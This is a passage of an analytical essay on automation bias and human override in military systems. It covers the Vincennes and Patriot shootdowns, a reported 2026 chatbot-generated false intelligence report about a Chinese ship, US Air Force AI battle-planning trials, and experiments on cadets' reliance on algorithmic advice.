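The crew's main clue to the aircraft's identity was its transponder, a device that answers a radio query with a code. The airliner was transmitting in Mode III, which does not distinguish civilian from military aircraft. Early in the flight, a separate unit that one operator used to query aircraft also registered a Mode II code, 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was not transmitting in Mode II. The operator had set the unit to the range of the airfield, and it stayed there as the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the code may have come from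 a military aircraft still on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and the crew entered that label in the ship's system.

The layout of the displays made a later mistake easier. The captain, Will Rogers, and his senior officers mainly watched four 42-inch-square screens that showed a flat map. The screens could show each aircraft's position, course, speed and label, but not its altitude in real time. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing or diving, an officer had to look at a table of numbers on a smaller console.

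On balance, the crew's other information pointed to an attack. Intelligence had warned of something unusual over the 4 July weekend. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, and an Iranian patrol aircraft about 60 miles away was well placed to guide an attacker. The approaching aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. It was flying within a civilian air corridor, but three or four miles from the centre line, and it had taken off 27 minutes late. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight. A standing instruction required the crew to treat any aircraft coming from Iran as an assumed enemy until they had reason to reclassify it.

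Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. Rogers learned of the possible threat about four minutes before that decision, and Crist estimates that he really had less than a minute to decide. In those minutes the ship was also turning sharply at 30 knots, and one of its two guns had jammed. Rogers had set his own display to the gunboats, which he considered more urgent, and relied on an officer beside him for the air picture. He did not fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles, apparently because it was not emitting the radar signals he would have expected from an attacker.

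Then a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. His own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists who joined the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who strongly expect an event reject readings that do not fit it. Later analysts have offered another explanation, that the system had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a different aircraft that was descending. The officer beside Rogers passed on the report without checking the altitude on the console in front of him, and said afterwards that he had no reason to doubt his men. Rogers gave the order to fire within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent.

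All 290 people on board died. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Navy would not discipline anyone, but planned to change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. In his own first public account, he had wrongly said that the aircraft was diving. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared that statement with Fogarty's finding that it was climbing.

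The two reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude mistake mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that any single piece of information would have decided the outcome, because even a climbing aircraft at 13,000 feet could attack from nine miles away. He also thought the wrong F-14 label had made little difference, since the crew would have treated the aircraft as an assumed enemy without it. Both men were reviewing the conduct of their own armed forces, and Iran supplied neither wreckage nor flight recorders. Crowe's argument about the label is still fairly convincing, but his argument about the altitude is less so, because Rogers had already held fire once when there was no sign of attack, and a reported dive was such a sign.

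According to the inquiry, Aegis held data that pointed towards a civilian flight, chiefly the steady climb, but it produced no identification for the crew to reject. Later summaries simplify this. Kahn and colleagues, for example, use the case to illustrate algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The crew also believed a machine reading, the Mode II code, that had nothing to do with the airliner. Within seven minutes, they trusted one reading too much and overlooked another, and any lesson about overriding machines should account for both errors.

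### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system, whose manual and auto-fire modes were mentioned earlier, uses software that labels an object by comparing its movement on radar with stored profiles of different threats. During the invasion of Iraq, the software twice labelled an allied aircraft, or a false radar track near one, as an enemy missile.

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, whose findings were published in 2004, judged the classification criteria too broad because they covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world rather than only those Iraq might plausibly fire. The battery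 queried the aircraft's transponder but got no answer, probably because the transponder had failed.

The battery's crew had little other information. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the normal voice and data links to their battalion headquarters, which had a wider picture of the sky. They had about a minute to decide. They believed a missile was coming at them and fired in self-defence. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

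On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the software reported an incoming ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the track was false and probably came from interference between Patriot radars that were too close together. An officer at the battalion headquarters ordered the launchers brought to readiness to prepare for a possible engagement. But the system was in automatic mode, and only the launchers' standby setting had kept it from firing. Once the launchers were ready, it fired without a further order. The officer had the formal power to stop the attack but did not realise that readying the launchers would let the system fire.

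Between the two shoot-downs, a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. He damaged the radar but hurt nobody. He may have had better grounds for suspicion than the Patriot crews, though he too attacked his own side.

The crews' training helps explain why they did not doubt the labels. The British inquiry found that the training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, not on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied the incidents, reached a similar view in *Patriot Wars* (2017) and argued that rote drills do not prepare crews to supervise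 an automated system.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the main campaign, while the Iraqi air force did not fly. Almost anything in the sky was therefore friendly, which gave crews a reason to doubt a surprising label. But Iraq was also firing ballistic missiles, so crews who ignored every warning might have saved three airmen and let a missile hit a headquarters or a barracks full of soldiers. The task force counted nine missiles that threatened areas Patriot protected. Patriot engaged all nine, and the task force judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful.

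### The Chinese ship in spring 2026

The evidence for the 2026 incident is much thinner. On 18 September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. The intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen relied on four anonymous sources.

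An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst fed it both kinds of material. The difference matters for assigning blame, because in the first account the software found and combined the material itself, while in the second the analyst chose what to give it.

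The analyst then used AI again, to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. For example, a manifest might list vacuum pumps, and an intercepted message might link the buyer to a company under sanctions. A chatbot might then suggest that the pumps are for enriching uranium. In the analyst's notes, the manifest, the intercept and the chatbot's guess would be separate items, but a formatted report might say only that the ship is carrying pumps for an enrichment plant. That sentence would look and sound the same as one based on an inspector's photograph, so a reader couldn't tell that part of it was a guess.

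A careful analyst can prevent this by stating where each claim comes from and how certain it is. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to do so long before AI. In her view, AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from. An analyst who uses the same kind of tool for both the analysis and the write-up also loses a chance to catch an unsupported claim, since people sometimes discover that they cannot support a sentence when they have to write it themselves.

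Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report and found that AI had helped produce it. They called off the operation. One source said the report had "almost started a war". That is one person's opinion, and boarding the ship could have led to shooting or only to a furious diplomatic protest.

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP report, adds that CNN did not say where the ship was bound. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced an error. The Indian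 Express credits more experienced analysts with catching the mistake, but Keating writes that CNN's report does not make clear how it was discovered. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command answered CNN's questions. These articles all retell the same CNN story, so they do not independently confirm it.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, the material they released does not independently establish the failure either. If investigators get access, the most useful documents would be the analyst's exchanges with the chatbot and the report as first sent out, which would show whether the software invented the claim, misread an ambiguous entry, or offered a possibility that the analyst presented as fact.

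### Evidence from somewhere else, and time to use it

In all four incidents, some relevant evidence existed apart from the output that people acted on or doubted. The incidents differed in whether that evidence reached the person deciding, and whether that person could use it in time to act. A general rule to trust people or to trust machines explains poorly why Petrov's decision turned out well and the decision on the Vincennes turned out terribly.

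| Incident | Was the machine right? | Other evidence | Time to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | No | Five missiles made little sense as a first strike; other operators saw nothing | A few minutes, and he used them |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Right on altitude; a stray code suggested a fighter | The altitude on nearby consoles | Less than a minute, but one glance would have been enough |
| Patriot, 2003 | No | Nearly every aircraft was friendly; headquarters had a wider picture | About a minute for the Tornado, without normal links to headquarters |
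| Chinese ship, 2026 | No, according to CNN's sources | The manifest and the original intelligence | Enough for a late check; the total is unknown |

Evidence is independent here if it could still be right when the machine is wrong. Petrov's reasoning about first strikes met this test, because sunlight on clouds could not affect it. The reports aboard the Vincennes that the aircraft was descending may not have met it. Three other crew members agreed with the petty officer, but the inquiry could not tell whether each had read the altitude or had only heard him announce it. A captain with no time to ask may take four people repeating one mistake as strong confirmation. In the case of the Chinese ship, officers who received the report from two offices would have had no more evidence than if they had received it once.

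Human mistakes can also look like machine output. After the Vincennes crew entered the label F-14, the system kept it as the aircraft's identity, and Crist called the result "a positive, authoritative identification". The chatbot's claim about the ship similarly gained authority once it appeared in the form of an official report. An officer who considers only whether to trust the computer will miss that the information on the screen may be a colleague's guess.

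Whether there is enough time to check depends on the check. Rogers could not have established in 30 seconds who was flying the aircraft, but his air-defence officer could have read its altitude in one or two. Even a short delay might have changed the label on the Tornado that the Patriot crew shot down, but the crew had no way to know this and thought a delay might kill them. More time does not help much if nobody has a reason to start checking. The officials dealing with the Chinese ship apparently had time to go back to the original intelligence, but they did so only after aircraft had taken off.

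More automation might have prevented some of these deaths without requiring better human judgment. A screen that showed "ascending" in large letters would have given Rogers evidence against his crew's report, and a data link to headquarters might have saved the Tornado. But a program that fired at every unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and kept approaching the ship would also have shot down Flight 655, probably sooner, because Rogers held his fire when the plane was 20 miles away.

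The incidents give some support to Santoro's objection to hurried overrides by people with no extra information, but following the machine in those conditions is not safe either. The Patriot crews faced roughly those conditions and followed a wrong label. Anything that might have saved the aircraft, such as narrower criteria or better training, had to be in place before their minute to decide began.

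### Why famous cases give no rate

A tally of these incidents, with one for the human override and two or three against careless trust, would mean very little because cases become famous for their consequences. When a crew follows a correct warning and shoots down a missile, the event gets only a line in a report, as happened with the nine Iraqi missiles. An officer who rejects a correct warning about a minor threat and suffers no harm may never learn of the mistake.

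Suppose a system issues 1,000 warnings, 10 of them false, and operators reject 30, including 8 of the false ones. They have overridden the system rightly 8 times and wrongly 22 times. If each of the 8 correct overrides saved an airliner, and most of the 22 mistakes wasted only some time or ammunition, the public record will contain the eight successes and hardly any of the mistakes. The overrides might still have been worthwhile overall, since airliners matter more than ammunition. But nobody could tell from the eight stories how often doubtful operators are right.

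Secrecy distorts the record further. The Petrov incident stayed secret for years, and the incident with the Chinese ship became known because people talked to reporters. Shooting down an airliner is much harder to hide. The published cases may therefore include too many disasters from some systems and too many narrow escapes from others, and the direction of the overall bias is unclear.

Knowing how often people used a system only partly solves the problem. Patriot crews shot down two aircraft in a campaign of about 41,000 sorties, a rate of one fatal mistake for every 20,500 flights. That rate does not show how often the software mislabelled an aircraft and the crew correctly held fire, which we would need to know to estimate the value of human checking. Even less is known about chatbots. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service within five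 months and entered tens of millions of prompts. One of CNN's sources said that false AI output had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community, but did not say how often, or how much of it anyone had caught.

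## The US Air Force trials of AI-written battle plans

Unlike the famous incidents, a trial can show how often people and software succeed at the same kind of problem. The US Air Force has run a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the third, held in September 2025, the best program wrote plans in under a minute, and the Air Force rated 97% of them viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were rated viable.

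### How a sprint works

During a sprint of about two weeks, small teams of programmers, most of them from private companies, write software for one narrow planning task. Battle managers, the officers and enlisted personnel who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, then try it in simulated combat. The 805th Combat Training Squadron, which tests command methods, hosts the sprints in an unclassified office in Las Vegas so that companies and allies can take part. The Air Force picks each task from its Transformational Model, which splits the work of command into 52 decisions.

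DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), based partly on a visit to the second sprint, reports that developers often sat next to the battle managers and improved the software as they heard criticism. The Air Force asked that the companies not be named, so outsiders cannot compare the results with the same firms' other work.

### The three sprints of 2025

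The first sprint, in April 2025, involved four company teams, one military team, and battle managers from the United States and Canada. For each object on the battlefield, the software had to work out which actions, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it, were possible, permissible and desirable. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official press article, reports that the battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software.

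With the software, the average decision time of the human-machine team fell seven-fold. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and generated three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". But the run without software came first, and by the second run the battle managers had practised once and spent days helping developers refine the tools. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice. Letting half of the crews start with the software would have separated the effect of the software from that of practice.

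In the second sprint, in July, six company teams and one military team worked on a task called "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon or unit for a target. The software produced a ranked list, often with reasons, and the battle manager picked from it. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the machines made recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams, and were about as accurate as people.

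Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that runs the sprints, was more guarded. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he says that the software generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to generate three, but that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of a plan that proposed using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather.

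His account is consistent with the official one, because software can make errors no more often than people do and still make many. One company's tool gave valid recommendations about 70% of the time, and the Air Force said that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. Software and people can also make different kinds of errors at the same rate. Breaking Defense notes that subtle mistakes take more expertise to catch. Choosing an infrared missile for use under cloud is one such mistake, since everything else about the pairing may be right.

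The third sprint involved planning whole courses of action. According to the Air Force's description, excerpted on the procurement website BidNet Direct, the software starts with a target and a weapon already matched to it, works out what supporting actions the attack needs, and plans a web of events that leaves every participant somewhere acceptable. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team that runs the sprints, gives the example of a bomber that could approach from several directions. Each approach carries its own risks and needs different help from tankers, jammers and reconnaissance aircraft.

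Seven development teams, six of them from companies, took part alongside American, Canadian and British operators. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. The best-known results come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, which the Air Force published in January 2026. It quotes Ohlund as saying that machine recommendations came in under a minute, up to 90% faster than traditional methods, and that the best tools reached 97% viability. It also gives the human figures, which were 19 minutes and 48% viability.

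### How much the 97% depends on the set-up

The 97% score is for one company's tool. The Air Force gave neither the average for the seven teams nor the lowest score, and choosing the best tool after seeing the results biases its score upward. Suppose seven tools each had an 85% chance of producing a viable plan, and graders marked 30 plans from each. By luck alone, the highest of the seven scores would average about 93%. Selection could therefore explain several percentage points, but hardly a gap of 49.

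Neither Henley nor Ohlund's later interview gives the number of plans, names the graders, explains what separated a pass from a fail, or mentions whether the graders knew which plans came from software. If each plan simply passed or failed, a rate that rounds to 97% needs at least 29 plans, and one that rounds to 48% needs at least 21. The 95% confidence interval is about 83% to 99% for 28 passes out of 29, and about 28% to 68% for 10 out of 21. These ranges do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap even with the smallest samples that fit the figures. The calculation assumes that the plans succeeded or failed independently, but ten plans that one tool writes for one problem may all share a fault.

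The preparation of the data matters more. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund explains that people and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages of documents with spreadsheets on missiles and jammers and a statement of what the commander wanted. The company behind the winning tool had put all the data into a common format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. The time of under a minute covers writing the plans but not this preparation. An army could prepare missile statistics in peacetime, but not reports that arrive during the battle.

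The human score also reflects difficult conditions. The organisers deliberately took operators outside their normal training, gave them one hour, and kept them under pressure. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators could not use their normal secret networks and data, so they worked with unclassified approximations. Ohlund says that "the computer does not forget", whereas people often forgot or misremembered the new material.

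The 48% still matters despite these limitations, since real wars also present tired staffs with problems they did not train for. It probably reflects something real about how people plan in an hour from unfamiliar documents, but it is much less informative about an experienced staff working on a familiar problem. The Air Force did not publish a comparison under those conditions. Ohlund raised most of these caveats himself, and he told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

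### What a viable plan can leave out

According to War on the Rocks, a plan was viable and tactically valid if it could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. Henley also lists timing, routes and risk among the factors the software took into account. For an airstrike, graders might ask whether the bomber reaches its tanker before it runs low on fuel and whether the jamming aircraft arrive before enemy radar can detect the bomber. The measure is useful because a plan that fails on these points can get its crews killed, and because graders can agree on it more easily than on whether a strike is wise.

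But a viable plan may still be a poor choice. In the earlier example of two plans and a wider war, both plans could be viable, because the depot near the border is within range and the aircraft have enough fuel. The published descriptions of DASH mention risk without specifying which risks, and they do not mention the political aim of the operation, the chance that another state joins the war, or an ally's consent to the use of its bases. If a commander's written intent had ruled out strikes near the border, the tools could have taken that into account, but not a concern that nobody wrote down.

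The trials took some account of legal and moral limits. The tools in the first sprint had to work within the rules of engagement, and DefenseScoop lists risk to civilians among the factors battle managers weigh when they choose a weapon. The public results do not show how much either counted towards a score. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, warns against relying too much on quantitative measures in planning. He cites the failures of Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary whose department counted enemy dead as a sign of progress in Vietnam. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DASH, because body counts were used to measure success in the war, while viability measures only whether a plan could be carried out. It would be fair to a headquarters that saw a 97% viability rate and stopped asking what the plan was meant to achieve.

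The third sprint also tested weather poorly. The simulation could not fully include it, so people announced its effects by hand, for example by declaring an airfield closed. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that the newer tools had stopped making weather mistakes, such as the infrared missile under cloud in the second sprint.

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, said that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions", imperfect but a good foundation. Her figure is an impression of how complete those plans were, so it isn't directly comparable with the 97%, which is a share of plans. She may also have been using another company's tool. Both figures could be accurate if plans counted as workable even when an operator still had to finish them.

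### Comparing people with machines is different from testing the team

The third sprint's figures compare plans written by people with plans written by software. In a headquarters, the quality of the final plan would also depend on how well the reviewing officer could tell the software's good plans from its bad ones, and on what replaced the plans the officer rejected.

In an example with invented rates, an officer reviews 100 plans from a tool whose plans are viable 97% of the time. The officer catches two-thirds of the bad plans but also wrongly rejects a tenth of the good ones, and replaces each rejected plan with a new one that has a 48% chance of being viable. About 93 of the final plans would be viable, compared with 97 if the officer had accepted them all. If only 70% of the tool's plans were viable, the same officer would raise the total from 70 to about 76.

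The choice of replacement plan matters as much as the officer's ability to spot a flawed one. If the officer took the next plan on the tool's list and it was just as likely to be viable as the first, the totals would rise to about 99 and 82. Repairing the rejected plan, which is roughly what Nguyen and General Claude describe, might raise them further. So the DASH results count against overriding the software to write a new plan in a hurry, at least when the only objection concerns fuel and timing. They have little bearing on rejecting a plan for reasons other than viability.

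The Air Force has tested people working with software but has published few results. The Department of War writes that the final demonstrations of the second sprint compared human-only with human-machine performance, but the figures it gives describe the software's output. In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger event called MASH. *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* (Henley) reports a before-and-after comparison from one battle manager there. His team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and with the tool it completed five or six. This is one participant's estimate, and his team was also gaining practice that week.

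| Event | People alone | Software alone | People using software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Baseline run, no figures published | Three times as many valid solutions, errors on a par | Decisions seven times faster |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in 8 seconds, errors on a par | Tested, no accuracy figure published |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool | No viability figure published |
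| MASH, May 2026 | One tasking in up to an hour | No figure published | Five or six taskings in that time, by one participant's account |

Operators also came to trust the software more. Nguyen began the third sprint as a sceptic, and Henley presents the growing trust as a success. It may be, but more trust alone does not show that operators rely on the software to the right degree. A trial could measure that by mixing faulty plans with sound ones and counting how many of each the operators reject. The published accounts of DASH describe no such test.

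### Linking the tools together

MASH linked the three functions from 2025 in a chain. One program proposed what could be done about an object, another ranked the weapons or units that could do it, and a third added supporting aircraft and other help. Each simulation used programs from different companies, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

A score for one planning step does not measure the reliability of the whole process, because errors can accumulate across steps. If each of three programs were right 97% of the time, and a mistake in any of them spoiled the plan, about 91% of plans would be sound. At 90% each the figure would be 73%, and at 70% it would be 34%. Writing courses of action is one of 13 steps that the Air Force's model requires for an executable plan, and if each of the 13 were done correctly 97% of the time, about two-thirds of plans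 would be sound. Human staffs also pass mistakes along, and people who check the work between steps would catch some of them.

DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), written after MASH, quotes Ohlund as saying that the analysis was still under way and early trends showed much faster decisions, but he gave no viability rate. Another sprint in July 2026 included runs with and without the companies' tools, and the rules of engagement changed partway through. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that software measured each run as it happened, but the article includes none of the measurements. The July trial seems to have included the right comparison for judging a human-machine team, so its data would be more useful than the well-known figures from the year before.

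### Whether more options give the commander more choice

The Air Force answers worries about machine-written plans by saying that the tools give commanders more options and leave the decision to people. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts the sprints, says in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that a human will always make the final decision. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that a battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation anyway. The manager's job is to prepare options for a general, and Ohlund wants computers to do that work so that the right commander gets a better "menu of decisions".

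Some evidence supports the claim about choice. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in the second sprint, told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, though a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He saw value in a program that suggests options he would not have considered.

The number of options is less reassuring. In the second sprint, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An operator who gave each solution five seconds would need over eight hours to look at them all, and would probably read only the top of the list. A tool with a 70% validity rate would have produced about 1,800 invalid solutions among those 6,000. Many of the rest may have been small variations on one another.

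Ohlund uses "on the loop" more loosely than usual, to mean that the computer makes and prioritizes all the recommendations and a person "will then just make some final decisions". His description fits the commander's position rather well, because it makes clear how much of the choosing happens before the commander sees the options. Ohlund adds that the experiments should help senior leaders decide where to limit the machine's role in moral and ethical decisions, and that this work is far from complete.

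In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, suggests keeping the software's task narrow enough that operators have a fairly good idea of what the result should look like and can check it. This fits the early sprints better than the later ones. Battle managers choose weapons for single targets daily, but a plan across air, sea, space and cyber is the kind of problem on which people scored 48%. An operator who could not have written such a plan may struggle to find its flaws, though checking a plan is often easier than writing one.

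After the July 2026 sprint, Ohlund said the Air Force was moving towards ambiguous problems in which people must weigh trade-offs and there is "no perfect answer". Several conflicting plans may be viable for such problems, so graders will need a different scoring method, and the Air Force has not yet published one.

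## Experiments on when people follow or reject an algorithm's advice

The Air Force has not published a test of whether operators reject the plans they should, but researchers have run such tests on simpler tasks. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had taken the same test in 2022.

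### Ten aircraft and a chance to switch

Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. The clues were the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, participants saw ten more aircraft, five easier and five harder. They had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. Some pictures partly hid the clues, and the hardest hid one clue completely.

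After giving a first answer, participants received advice from a supposed team member. The survey described the team member as either an algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. It randomized both the description and whether the advice was right, so roughly half of the advice was wrong. Participants then saw their first answer again and could keep it or switch. In a few rounds they received no advice, and their first answer stood.

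Kahn and colleagues count it as automation bias when a cadet correctly answers "friendly" but switches to "enemy" on the algorithm's advice. They count it as algorithm aversion when a cadet wrongly answers "friendly" and keeps that answer after the algorithm advises "enemy".

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person switches to the advice** | Correct use | Automation bias |
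| **Person keeps the first answer** | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

Recording both answers separates mistakes that the advice caused from mistakes that the person would have made anyway. But when the advice agrees with a wrong first answer, it may discourage the participant from reconsidering, and comparing the two answers won't reveal that effect. The survey also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants never had to notice a problem that the algorithm had failed to report.

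### A little knowledge of AI

The 702 members of the public came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the aircraft test to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, those who knew a little to trust it too much, and those who knew a lot to fall in between. To test this, they built an index of each person's background in AI from two quiz questions, familiarity with the subject, and experience such as programming.

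When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle of the range, and 16% for those with the most. The figures for quiz knowledge alone were 22%, 25% and 16%. Horowitz and Kahn predicted this rise and fall, but the differences are modest. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions fully, so the estimate for the highest level of quiz knowledge is based on very few people.

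Switching wasn't always a mistake, since half of the advice was right. Horowitz and Kahn found that among participants who had done badly in practice, accuracy with the algorithm's help rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. This is some evidence against the possibility that the best-informed people in that group switched less because they ignored good advice as well as bad.

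Participants' skill also affected how much they relied on the advice. Those who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched their answer after an algorithm's advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got none right. This seems sensible, because people who can do the task need less help.

### What the cadets did

Kahn and colleagues looked for bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the picture. Cadets switched to an algorithm's wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), compared with 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) for the public.

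These totals appear to include rounds in which the advice was right, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice. A regression restricted to rounds with wrong advice gives higher figures. After adjusting for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI, it estimates the chance of following wrong advice at 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). Another version of the regression estimates the gap directly at 10.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.9, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 18 points. The cadets very probably did better than the public on this test, but how much better is uncertain, partly because they made only 20 such mistakes.

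The result for algorithm aversion is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report rates of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, though they had expected the cadets to do better here too. They conclude that both groups were far more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

The counts give reason to doubt this. The 516 trials roughly equal the number of easier rounds in which cadets received an algorithm's advice. If the advice was right in half of them, or 258, then subtracting the 229 cases of aversion leaves only about 29 in which a cadet switched to the right answer. But the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so in most of those 258 rounds the advice probably matched the answer they had already given. The 44% figure therefore seems to count many cases of agreement with the algorithm as rejections of its advice.

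Kahn and colleagues say they limited the analysis to advice that contradicted the first answer, but the numbers do not fit that description well. The same reading does explain the regression, since 20 mistakes in 258 rounds with wrong advice is 7.8%, close to the adjusted 8.3%. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence of how often people accept bad advice, but poor evidence of how often they refuse good advice.

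The cadets switched more often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it described the adviser as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made almost no difference to them. The public switched at nearly the same rate for both levels of testing. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated reliance, and it would be a good habit outside the survey. Within the survey, though, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so it did not help the cadets tell good advice from bad.

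### Whether training made the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Defense One (2026) went further, reporting that cadets "can be trained" to be more appropriately sceptical. Kahn and colleagues did not assign the training at random, and the cadets differed from the public in many other ways. They had won places at a selective academy, and they took the test three years after the public did, when chatbots had become common. They also all studied in the United States, while the comparison group came from nine countries.

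They were also better at recognising aircraft. The public got 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

In the regression, background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. This is some evidence against the explanation from training, because if knowledge of AI had protected the cadets, one would expect better-informed participants in general to make fewer of these mistakes. However, the regression tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found. The cadets' advantage might also come from another part of their education, such as practice in making decisions with serious consequences, or from the kind of person who applies to West Point.

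Participation was also voluntary. The course director invited 529 cadets, and 44.6% completed the survey in return for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. If the cadets who did not take part would have followed wrong advice as often as the public, the rate for all 529 would be about 13.8%. That is still below the public's 18.2%, but the gap would be less than half as large. This assumption is pessimistic, and the members of the public also chose to take part.

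An academy could test the effect of training fairly cheaply by giving its AI course to a random half of a class a term early, then running the aircraft test before the other half takes the course.

### From a survey to a headquarters

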